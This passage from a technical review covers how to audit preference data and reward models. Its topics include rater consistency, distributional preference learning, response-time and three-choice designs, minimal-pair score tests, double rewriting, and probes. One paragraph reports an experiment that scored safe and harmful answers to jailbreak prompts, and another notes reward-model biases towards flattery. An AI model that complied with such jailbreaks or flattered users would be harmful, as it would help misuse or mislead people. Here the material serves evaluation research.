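*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes one of the few repeat tests of choices between chatbot answers. Ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Random guessing would have matched less than 50% of the time, because people could also call a tie. The sample is small, but if it is typical, slight preferences are a weak basis for dividing people into groups.

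Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in existing data by searching PRISM for cases where one person had scored nearly identical questions and answers more than once. Of 683 pairs of scores, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median rater's rate was higher, at 56%, presumably because a few consistent people supplied many of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, 36% of 673 pairs differed by that much.

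The PluriHarms figure exaggerates the problem, since some of the similar requests differed in harm. When the researchers judged two requests to be equivalent, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

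Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given clearly different scores to identical answers from the same model. They attributed 25 of these to the rater having no real opinion. In one, a rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases seemed to reflect confusion about the task, and one a real but unsettled opinion.

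This breakdown doesn't show how common guessing is, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed and classified them by their own judgement of the content. Only four of the 44 cases concerned moral or political questions, and the researchers attributed none of those four to a lack of opinion. Scores are also less stable than choices, because a rater who is more generous on Tuesday than on Monday may score both answers 20 points higher and still prefer the same one.

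#### Running the check

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a sensible design for checking rater consistency, although its raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. It repeated some pairs after a long delay and in the opposite order, and the raters reproduced 16 to 19 of 24 scores exactly, depending on the kind of similarity. Reversing the order matters for preferences too, because someone who always clicks the answer on the left would seem perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same. The researchers also included pairs of identical answers to catch inattentive raters.

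In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so discarding inconsistent raters also removes a disproportionate number of lenient ones. In an audit of refusals, that could turn an even split into an apparent majority for refusing. The auditor should report the mean and the spread both with and without the inconsistent raters.

Two raters can each give consistent answers when shown the same comparison twice and still be answering different questions. If the instructions ask for the more helpful answer, one rater may take that to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. The auditor will then find a stable disagreement that clearer instructions might remove. The quickest way to find out is probably to ask a few raters from each side to explain their choices.

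A rater's choices could also be stable because of working conditions rather than settled preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may change what raters reward, and that people on the same project may change in the same direction. They have not yet tested this hypothesis on raters. If they are right, a repeat under the same conditions would reproduce the effect, so an auditor who suspects it should schedule some repeats after a break or a change of task.

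## Auditing preference data from anonymous raters

Large preference datasets are often anonymous, as Echenique and colleagues point out, or contain too few choices by each rater to estimate that person's preferences. If the raters in such a dataset split evenly on the two dementia answers, an auditor can't tell from more votes whether the raters disagree or are indifferent. The auditor needs other evidence, such as how often raters choose each answer over a third, how strongly they feel or how quickly they choose.

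### What anonymous votes leave open

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split can come from three different populations. Raters may waver, so each could easily choose differently on another day. They may form two groups with stable, opposing preferences. Or they may see no difference and pick at random because the form has no option for a tie. The paper proves that if two populations produce the same split, any test based only on the votes will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

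An uneven split of votes reveals little more than an even one. If a choice of the verdict counts as +1 and a choice of the open ending as −1, each rater has an average score over many imagined repetitions. Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement by the variance of these averages across raters. The variance is 0 if every rater has the same probability of picking the verdict, and 1 if half the raters always pick the verdict and the other half always pick the open ending. For two equal camps with weights of +2 and −2, it is 0.58. If the average of all the votes is μ, persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 1 − μ². A 70/30 split allows values up to 0.84. Only a very lopsided split narrows the range much, such as 95/5, where the limit is 0.19.

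### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which can be applied to ordinary anonymous choices. The reward model gives each answer a bell curve of scores, with a mean m and a standard deviation s, instead of a single score. The curve represents the range of scores that the answer would get as the hidden context varies, for example from one rater to another. The predicted probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

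P(A chosen over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

with Φ as in the formula for the opposed share. When a rater has picked A, the training penalty is

−log Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

If the two means are equal, the fraction is zero and the predicted probability is 50%, whatever the standard deviations are. The penalty is then 0.69 for both narrow and wide curves, so a minimal pair that splits raters evenly gives the model no information about s. The model can learn s only from comparisons with answers that have a higher or lower mean.

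Suppose we add a third answer, muddled and without a verdict, to the dementia pair, and every rater gives clear organisation a weight of +2.

| Comparison | Raters split between +2 and −2 on verdicts | Raters indifferent to verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict over open ending | 50% | 50% |
| Open ending over muddled answer | 88% | 88% |
| Verdict over muddled answer | 74% | 88% |

Only the last row differs, because raters who object to verdicts are torn there. The model fits the middle column by giving the verdict answer the same mean as the open ending but a larger standard deviation. If the other two answers have equal standard deviations, the verdict answer's standard deviation is about 2.4 times theirs.

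However, the formula treats the scores of two answers as independent, whereas a rater who dislikes a verdict in one answer will dislike it in the other too. If half of all answers have a verdict, whether clear or muddled, raters are less predictable on mixed pairs, where only one answer has a verdict, than on matching pairs, as in the earlier example of a firm score. The formula gives a mixed pair a variance of s_A² + s_B², which is halfway between the variance for two verdict answers and the variance for two open ones. Because it can't represent mixed pairs as less predictable than both kinds of matching pair, the fitted standard deviations may not single out verdicts at all. The method should work best for a contested property that most rival answers lack. It correctly found the divisive options in the simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, where only a fifth of the options were divisive.

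#### The helpful and harmless data

For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with

r² = variance of m / (variance of m + average of s²)

where the variance and the average are taken across answers. An r² of 1 means that the answers themselves account for all the variation in scores, and 1 − r² is the share due to hidden context.

In HH-RLHF, the dataset used to test this method, some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings, and 0.53 for one trained on both without knowing which instruction applied. A second version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of score levels instead of a bell curve, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets of ratings.

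The drop appeared in both versions, so the method responds to conflicting instructions. But the levels aren't comparable between versions, since 0.53 is the combined figure in one and the harmlessness figure in the other. An auditor who calculates a single r² of 0.53 therefore can't tell whether it is low. The number is useful if the auditor can split the data by source, instructions or date and check whether r² is lower for the whole than for the parts.

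Another part of the experiment suggests that the spread can also identify particular answers. The researchers used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and paired a safe answer to each prompt with one that gave the help. When they ranked the answers by mean score, the harmful answer came first in 30.5% of pairs with the bell-curve version and 32.1% with the other. Ranking by the lowest 1% of the predicted scores reduced these figures to 20.3% and 13.4%. With bell curves, this change can move the safe answer into first place only if the harmful answer has the wider curve. The model had therefore given a wider spread to at least some of the harmful answers, which one instruction rewards and the other penalises.

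Disagreement caused by opposed instructions is easy to detect, however. Zhang and colleagues applied the same bell-curve loss to ordinary disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The resulting models identified pairs on which raters had significant preferences in opposite directions with AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.573, respectively, where 0.5 is guessing. They also predicted only 53% and 57% of individual choices correctly, compared with 65% to 68% for single-score models trained on the same data.

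A wide spread is also ambiguous, since it can come from stable camps of raters, mixed instructions or answers that raters find hard to judge. But it is evidence against indifference, because raters who don't care about verdicts have no reason to choose less predictably when one of the answers contains a verdict.

### Strength ratings and ties

Some rating forms let raters call a tie or say how much better the preferred answer is. This makes the minimal pair itself informative. Zhang and colleagues assume that each rater has a score gap between the two answers. A gap of less than half a point either way is a tie, a gap between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. If the average gap is zero, the labels depend on how widely the gaps vary:

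| Label | Standard deviation of 0.5 | Standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| Slight preference, either way | 31% | 35% |
| Significant preference, either way | 0.3% | 45% |

An auditor who has these labels for minimal pairs can count them. Many significant preferences on both sides suggest that raters disagree, and many ties suggest that they are indifferent.

Ties alone are less informative. According to Saravanan and colleagues, a tie button shows what share of raters has no preference, but not whether the others consistently disagree or merely waver. The share of ties does limit how much persistent disagreement there can be. If 60% of raters call a tie and the rest split evenly, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Strength ratings help with the remaining raters as long as those who waver don't report strong preferences. This is only partly true, since ChatGPT users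 in the earlier repeat test didn't always stick to even their strong preferences.

#### Predicting disagreement from the text

Most pairs in a large dataset have only one rating, so disagreement can't be measured by counting ratings. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models on pairs with several ratings, to predict from the text alone which other pairs would divide raters. Their main model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's score, like the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, but it learns from the full set of labels, including ties. It also partly addresses the problem of treating the two answers' scores as independent, by allowing them to be correlated and assuming a stronger correlation when more raters called a tie.

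This model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. It predicted individual choices as well as the single-score models did, so modeling disagreement did not reduce its accuracy. A different model, which predicts how raters' scores for an answer will be distributed from 1 to 5, reached a higher AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2. It treats an answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

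These results are modest. In about 11% of MultiPref pairs, raters have significant preferences for opposite responses. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold so that the model wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs. If the model's divisiveness ratings follow bell curves of equal width for divided and other pairs, an AUROC of 0.615 means that it would catch about 19% of the divided pairs, and about four in five flags would be false. In HelpSteer2, where 15% of pairs are divided in this way and the AUROC is 0.648, it would catch 23% of the divided pairs under the same assumptions, and about seven in ten flags would be false.

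A detector this weak can still help an auditor decide what to read first. Zhang and colleagues used their 1-to-5 model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test set drawn from real conversations, by how divisive the answers of five leading models were. They read the top 50. In 21 cases some models complied and others refused, and in eight the request was ambiguous. They don't report how common such cases are in the rest of WildBench, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped. It did lead them to refusals, though, and harm ratings also suggest that refusals are likely to divide raters.

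### Response time

People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they don't. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological theory of this pattern. In the model, a rater accumulates evidence about which answer is better, and the running total fluctuates randomly while drifting towards the preferred answer. The rater chooses when the total reaches a boundary, either b for answer A or −b for answer B. The drift, v, is how much better the rater finds A, and b is how much evidence the rater requires before choosing.

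In this model, the probability of picking A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry rule with a weight of 2bv. The paper also gives a formula for the distribution of response times, from which it follows that

average time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When v is zero, the average time is b². With a boundary of 1:

| Drift | Weight in log-odds | Picks the preferred answer | Average time |
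|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| ±0.5 | ±1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| ±1 | ±2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| ±2 | ±4 | 98% | 0.48 |

If an even split on the dementia pair comes from two camps with drifts of +2 and −2, the raters choose in about half the time that indifferent raters would need. Response times can therefore suggest whether evenly split raters are opposed or indifferent, with faster choices pointing to opposition. This is an inference from the model. Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate raters' average preference and don't test for opposition.

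The inference depends on raters being equally careful. A hurried, indifferent rater with a boundary of 0.7 takes 0.49 time units on average, almost the same as a careful rater with a strong preference. Reading time is another problem, since reading two long answers may take minutes while choosing between them takes seconds. The two dementia answers differ only in their closing sentence, so even a rater with strong views on verdicts has to read to the end before choosing.

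Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate the boundary from the fastest responses, which would tell an auditor how long indifferent raters should take. But if some raters are more careful than others, the estimate approaches the boundary of the least careful rater. The expected time for indifferent raters would then be too short, so an auditor could mistake opposed raters for indifferent ones. The researchers can correct for reading time if it is the same for everyone, but they leave reading times that vary between raters to future work.

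It is safer to include control pairs, such as two wordings of the same answer, that are as long as the real pairs. If the same pool of raters sees both, hurried raters will be fast on both, and reading times should be similar. Raters with opposing preferences would then choose faster on the real pairs than on the controls. In the ideal model, with weights of +2 and −2, about 70 responses to each kind of pair are enough to separate the average times by two standard errors. Variation in reading time would raise that number, perhaps by a lot.

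#### Strong feelings on one side

Response times can also show that one side cares more. In the earlier example of a mild majority, 80% of raters have a weight of +0.5 on verdicts and 20% have −4.6, so the votes split evenly. With a boundary of 1, raters who pick the verdict take 0.98 time units on average and those who reject it take 0.76, because most raters with strong preferences reject it.

Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate by giving fast choices more weight than slow ones. They prove that, if all raters share the same boundary, the estimate approaches the true average preference even when each rater makes only one choice. In the mild-majority example, it would approach the average weight of −0.52 instead of zero. On the data about smaller sums of money today and larger ones later, adding response times cut the gap between the estimate and the average of people's individual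 estimates from about seven degrees to about four. Choosing between sums involves almost no reading, so this is an easier case than comparing chatbot answers. The researchers add that response times take almost no effort to record, but that standard preference datasets don't include them. An auditor can therefore use them only for new data.

### Choosing among three answers

Raheja and Pochhi wrongly credit Qin and colleagues with the finding that identifying types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, not choices between two. The title in Raheja and Pochhi's reference list, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, belongs to a paper by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), which takes its positive result from a 2012 article by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues.

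To prove the negative result, suppose half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. One half picks answer A with probability σ(t) and the other with probability σ(−t), and these always average 50%. The raters therefore split evenly on every pair, just as they would if none of them cared about any property. This example requires the two groups to be opposed on every property. If all the raters also like clear organisation, comparisons with a muddled answer do contain information, and distributional preference learning relies on it.

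The positive result is that a single choice from three or more answers by each anonymous rater is enough to recover the full distribution of raters' weights. Raters don't even have to rank the answers they reject. The theorem requires:

- unlimited raters, whose choices follow the extension of the Bradley-Terry rule to several answers, in which an answer's chance of being picked is proportional to e^score;
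- scores that are weighted sums of known properties;
- answers that vary enough in all of those properties;
- no link between raters' weights and the answers they see;
- a distribution of weights without too many extreme values, which most common distributions satisfy.

An example shows why a third answer helps. Suppose an auditor offers raters two differently worded answers that end with a verdict and one that ends openly. Indifferent raters pick the open answer a third of the time. If half the raters have a weight of +2 on verdicts and half have −2, the first half pick the open answer 6% of the time and the second half 79%, for an average of 43%. The average is above a third because raters who want a verdict divide their choices between two answers, while those who don't mostly pick the same one. About 110 choices are enough to distinguish 43% from a third by two standard errors. With weights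 of +0.5 and −0.5, the average is only 34%, and the auditor would need about 11,000 choices.

Full rankings provide more information because raters with opposing views of the open ending tend to put it first or last. If raters rank the three answers by repeatedly picking the best of those left, the open ending comes second in a third of rankings when raters are indifferent to it, but in only 15% when they are split between +2 and −2.

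However, the choice rule may not hold for such similar answers. Indifferent raters might see only two real options, choose at random between a verdict and an open ending, and only then choose a wording. They would pick the open ending half the time, which an auditor could mistake for opposition. Auditors can test for this with control sets, each containing two similar answers and a third that differs in a way nobody is likely to care about.

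Chidambaram and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice among short descriptions of behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy". The researchers then used a version of DPO that alternates between estimating each rater's type and training a separate language model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best of these models predicted 58.4% of choices correctly when raters had chosen from three options, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when they had chosen from two. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three options. Models trained with the raters' true types predicted 76.0% and 77.3% of choices correctly for the opposites, so adding a third option closed only a small part of the gap.

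### What comparisons can't show about averages

An auditor who has found that raters have opposing preferences may want to know which answer raters value more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always show this. For any fixed procedure that turns comparisons into scores, there is some population of raters for which the scores don't rank the answers by their average value, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair by randomly chosen raters.

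Suppose 60% of raters in two populations value the verdict one point above the open ending. The other 40% value the open ending one point higher in the first population and three points higher in the second. On average, raters value the verdict 0.2 points more than the open ending in the first population and 0.6 points less in the second. If raters always pick what they value more, both populations choose the verdict 60% of the time. The procedure gets the same data from each, so it must rank the answers wrongly for one of them.

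The result for three answers doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that raters are less consistent when they care less, so their errors carry information about how strong their preferences are. Strength ratings give this information more directly, but only if "significantly better" means about the same to every rater. Response times do too, but only if raters are about equally careful.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a developer who trains a single language model for several types of user should aim for the average reward across types, and that this requires additional information about the raters. Even a little of this information brings a substantial improvement.

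### Comparing the signals

For an existing dataset of anonymous choices, distributional preference learning may be the only option, and its results on ordinary disagreement are weak. A developer who is still collecting data has better options, the most direct of which is to show some pairs to the same rater twice and link the two choices with a random code. The developer can then run the repeat check used for known raters without identifying anyone.

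| Signal | Cost | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| More votes on the same minimal pair | One rating per vote | An even split from an uneven one, but not opposition from indifference or guessing |
| Distributional preference learning | Training another reward model, with no new ratings | Opposition or erratic judgement from indifference, mainly when most rival answers lack the property |
| Tie button | A small change to the form | Raters with no preference from the rest, who may be opposed or wavering |
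| Strength ratings | A small change to the form and slightly more work per rating | Strong preferences on both sides from weak ones, if raters use the labels alike |
| Response time | Almost nothing to record, plus control pairs | Opposition from indifference, if raters are equally careful or control pairs show how fast they normally choose |
| Choice among three answers | More reading per choice, plus control sets | Opposition from indifference and, in theory, every group of raters from every other |
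| Repeats linked by a random code | One extra rating per repeat | Stable opposition from indifference and guessing |

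## Testing whether a trained reward model ignores a property

Evidence that raters have opposite preferences about a property doesn't show that the reward model learned to ignore it. The model may still favor or penalize the property because of its pretraining, because the property tends to accompany another that everyone likes, or because different raters supplied different kinds of question. The auditor therefore has to test the trained model itself, and should start with its scores because that requires no access to its internals.

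### Scoring minimal pairs

To test whether a reward model ignores verdicts, an auditor could collect several hundred family dilemmas like the dementia question. For each one, she needs two answers that differ only in whether they give a verdict. The difference between their scores measures how much the model rewards or penalizes a verdict on that question.

Some pairs should include advice to tell the mother the truth, and others should include advice not to. If a reward model raises its score for one verdict and lowers it for the other, the score gaps may average zero even though verdicts strongly affect its scores.

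The auditor also needs harmless rewordings, such as the same verdict phrased two ways at about the same length. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how rewording answers without altering their meaning can change which one a reward model prefers. A gap of 0.3 on a single pair may therefore be due only to the wording.

*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) applies similar logic to language models that answer questions from a document. Masking the correct answer might hurt performance simply because any masking does, so the study also masks something else as a placebo and subtracts that effect. In an audit of verdicts, harmless rewordings are the placebo. Their average effect shows how editing alone changes the score, and their spread shows how much scores vary when they should not.

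### What rewriting adds

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so an auditor will probably ask a language model to rewrite existing answers. The model will often change more than she asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was asked to change.

Comparing a text's score with that of its rewrite can mislead if the rewrite also changes something else. One experiment tested the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not change its score. The experimenters added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite these to start with a consonant. One original scored −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6. The difference suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but the reward model was reacting to the typos, which the rewrite had also removed.

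Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the rewritten review back into one that starts with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. Neither rewritten version has typos, so comparing them gives the correct answer of zero. For an answer that originally has the property:

effect = r(rewritten twice) − r(rewritten once)

For an answer that lacks the property, the subtraction is reversed. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

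The correction assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes are the same, on average, whether it adds or removes the property, and that these changes affect the score equally whether or not the answer has the property. The first assumption could easily fail for verdicts. A language model told to remove a verdict may also add a sentence recommending a counsellor, and a model told to add a verdict may also delete a caveat. Rewriting twice would not cancel those changes. The auditor should therefore compare the length and other obvious properties of the two rewritten versions, and read a sample.

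More careful editing also helps. He, Wu and colleagues (*RewardExplainer*, 2026) first have a language model find the exact words that carry a behaviour. In a second prompt, they tell the rewriter to change only those words where possible and to preserve everything else, including the answer's mistakes. They add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer of a pair and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and count a success only if both scores change as predicted.

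That standard is hard to meet. GPT-4o's suggestions about which behaviours explained a public reward model's preferences passed in only 36% of cases, and those from a language model that He and colleagues had trained for the task passed in 48%. A plausible explanation of a score is weak evidence until somebody tests it by editing the answer. The training He and colleagues used also favours behaviours that change the score, so an auditor can't expect such a tool to suggest a property that the reward model ignores. She has to supply the property herself, for instance from the rater data.

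### When an average counts as flat

Suppose the auditor scores 25 pairs and finds an average gap of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so the gap isn't significantly different from zero. But 0.3 is about the weight that the 60/40 split among raters produces in the earlier example, so she could easily mistake a diluted preference for a cancelled one.

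As with the raters' average weight, the test needs a margin chosen in advance, such as ±0.1, and the whole confidence interval must lie within it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the standard form of this equivalence test, with a 90% interval. This form is equivalent to two tests at the 5% level, one ruling out an average above +0.1 and the other an average below −0.1.

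With 400 pairs, an average gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1.0/√400 = 0.05. The 90% interval is 0.01 ± 1.645 × 0.05, or −0.07 to 0.09, so the average is flat by this standard. It would narrowly fail the stricter 95% standard suggested earlier for rater data, because the 95% interval reaches 0.11.

The auditor in this example was also lucky, because a test with 400 such pairs has only a 28% chance of passing even if the true average is exactly zero. Singh's planning formula gives 619 pairs for an 80% chance, but this is too few because the estimate can be either too high or too low. The real chance with 619 pairs is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 860.

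#### Choosing the margin

Training can magnify a small reward gap, so even a margin of ±0.1 may be too wide. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 would raise the share of answers with a verdict from 50% to 73%. Keeping that share below about 55% would require a margin of ±0.02, and therefore about 21,000 pairs. The right margin depends on how strongly the developer will train against the reward, so an auditor should ask for β before choosing a margin.

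The tester should also check the scale of the scores. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two public reward models on the same answer pairs. The average gap between the better and the worse answer was 4.5 to 9.4 points for Skywork, depending on the type of question, but only 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A test that treats effects within ±0.1 points as negligible would therefore make ArmoRM appear to ignore almost any property. One remedy is to convert the scores to log-odds by multiplying them all by the constant that makes them best predict raters' choices on new pairs.

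Instead of picking a margin, an auditor can report the smallest one at which the data would pass the test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of how well language models can report on their own computation, takes this approach. In the example above, the smallest margin is 0.01 + 0.082, or about 0.09. A developer who considers that too large can ask for more pairs.

### Opposite reactions that average zero

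The average gap may be near zero because the reward model reacts strongly in opposite directions on different questions. In the example with 400 pairs, the gaps had a standard deviation of 1.0. If harmless rewordings produce a standard deviation of only 0.3, removing their contribution leaves √(1.0² − 0.3²), or about 0.95, so the reward model is not ignoring verdicts. If the effects follow a bell curve, adding a verdict raises the score by more than half a point on about 30% of questions and lowers it by more than half a point on another 30%.

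If the score changes from harmless rewordings also have a standard deviation of 1.0, the verdict has no more effect than a change of wording, and the auditor has better grounds for saying that the model ignores it. Even then, with 400 pairs of each kind, real effects with a standard deviation of about 0.4 could go unnoticed because the model's scores are so noisy.

Singh found the same kind of cancellation when comparing two compressed versions of one language model on 1,000 mathematics questions. On 9.1% of the questions, only the first version was right, and on 8.5%, only the second was. These differences nearly offset each other, so the versions' overall accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points.

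A large spread could also arise because some verdicts are phrased clumsily and others well. To check, the auditor can write two independent versions of each pair. If the reward model rewards verdicts on some questions and penalizes them on others, the two gaps for the same question will usually agree, with a correlation of about 0.9 in the example. If clumsy phrasing explains the spread, the correlation will be much closer to zero.

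When the reactions are real, the auditor should next sort the questions by type and test each type separately. The raters in the earlier example, who liked verdicts on medical questions and disliked them on family questions, would produce such a pattern, with weights of +1.4 and −1.4. The auditor should confirm any types she finds this way on new questions.

### Regression on labelled properties

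Minimal pairs test one property at a time. To get a rough idea of many at once, an auditor can label existing answers and look for a relationship between the labels and the scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer for 19 properties, such as harmlessness, eloquence and refusal, and the researchers fitted

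r(answer) = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + error

where each t is 1 if the answer has the property, each β is the property's estimated effect, and α is a separate constant for each prompt. The constants keep easy or pleasant prompts from distorting the comparison.

Revel and colleagues ran the regression on two related reward models, only one of which had been trained on HH-RLHF. The effect of harmlessness was −0.85 without that training and +2.09 with it, while the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. An auditor could make the same comparison for a disputed property, before and after training on the ratings. If the effect of a verdict fell from 0.8 to zero, the ratings probably caused the change, but if it was zero both times, the ratings may never have affected it.

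But a regression is more easily confounded than a test with minimal pairs, because its coefficients can include the effects of correlated properties that nobody labelled. Reber and colleagues found that a simpler version of this approach, the difference in average score between answers with and without a property, gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting twice did. They suggest that reward models' apparent bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

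Labelling errors can make a property look ignored when it isn't. If half the answers have a property and the labels are wrong one time in five, a simple regression of reward on the labels will estimate only 60% of the property's true effect. The regression also averages over questions, so if the reward model favours the property on some questions and penalises it on others, the effects can cancel out. The regression is best used to choose which properties to test with minimal pairs.

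### Reading a property from the internal state

A flat score might mean that the reward model can't detect verdicts, or that it detects them but gives them no weight. To tell which is true, an auditor needs to examine the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes from the question and answer. She can do this with public models, but companies rarely allow it with their own.

The final score is usually a weighted sum of these numbers:

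r = w·h + b

The reward model's score is w·h + b, where h is the internal state just before the score, w is a list of weights called the reward head, and b is a constant. If adding a verdict changes h by an amount v, the score changes by w·v. This change is zero if v is zero or at right angles to w. In the second case, the model represents the verdict in a way that the head doesn't use.

Auditors usually use a probe, a simple classifier they train to predict from h whether an answer has the property. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high accuracy shows that the information is present in h, but not that the model depends on it. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it.

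A probe can recover a property from a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use that property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise with no bearing on the model's task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore recommends removing the property from the internal state and checking whether the output changes.

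In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's answers to true-or-false questions and a probe that could read truth from the model's internal state. Only about 12% of the internal features that the probe relied on most were also among those that the model's answers were most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

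This weakness matters less than usual in an audit of an ignored property, because the minimal pairs have already shown whether the score uses verdicts, and the probe only has to show that the model can represent them. The auditor should train the probe on some minimal pairs and test it on others with different questions and wording, so that it can't succeed by recognising the topic. She should also repeat the test with randomly assigned labels, where the probe ought to fail. If the probe succeeds with the real labels and the score doesn't change with the verdict, she can rule out the explanation that the model is unable to represent the property.

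Probes can also help when the score does depend on a property. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases related to length, overconfidence and flattery in five recent reward models and used probes to reduce the simpler kinds of bias.

#### Does the direction point along the reward head?

Nadaf's software measures how closely a property's direction, v, aligns with the reward head, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. It also adds some of v to the model's internal state and records how the score changes. For hedging, the alignment was 0.245 in Skywork and 0.080 in ArmoRM. Even the lower figure isn't obviously zero, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an alignment of about 0.016, though real internal states are less evenly spread than random ones.

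These figures need careful interpretation. In Skywork, the directions for confidence and for hedging both pointed towards higher scores, though the two properties are nearly opposites. Perhaps both directions included something else, such as fluent writing. Adding each of the six directions that Nadaf tested changed Skywork's score by about 2.9 times that direction's alignment, so the intervention added little information beyond the alignment. In the final layer, alignment is the score gap on minimal pairs in another form, so it isn't independent evidence.

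Tracing a score back to parts of the network is also unreliable. Nadaf ranked 64 parts of each model by how much they appeared to contribute to the score, then ranked them again by how much the score changed when he swapped their activity between two answers. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. He tested only three pairs of answers per model, but an auditor can't assume that a part with no apparent contribution has no effect.

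#### Sparse autoencoders

The earlier method for finding properties in preference data used a sparse autoencoder to break differences between answers into recurring features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build one into the reward model itself. It converts the internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any answer. The score is the sum of each feature's activity times its weight:

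r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

GPT-4o then describes each feature from examples that activate it. One feature activated on calculations and programming and had a small positive weight. Another activated on ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. When the researchers changed the weights of some safety-related features, the scores of the targeted answers changed substantially, while the scores of other answers changed little.

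In principle, an auditor could find the autoencoder's feature for verdicts and read its weight directly. The autoencoder learns its features from ordinary web text instead of the raters' choices, so a feature for a property can exist even if raters' preferences about that property cancel out. But no single feature may correspond to a verdict, or several features may each partly represent one, with weights that offset each other. GPT-4o's descriptions of the features may also be wrong. The auditor would still have to confirm the result with minimal pairs.

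*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related design that keeps only the features whose frequency differs most between the chosen and rejected answers, so it would probably discard a property that splits raters evenly. To find such properties, the discarded features may be more interesting to examine than the ones it keeps.

#### Principal components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a different decomposition in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. For each of about 550,000 pairs, they subtracted the model's internal state for the rejected answer from its internal state for the chosen answer. They then found the principal components, the directions along which these differences vary most, and tried each as a reward head.

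On pairs that tested user-friendliness, a small reward model's ordinary head picked the right answer 50.6% of the time, while the best of the first 100 components reached 79.8%. For humour, the figures were 69.0% and 96.4%. The model's internal state therefore seems to contain information about these properties that the ordinary head barely uses.

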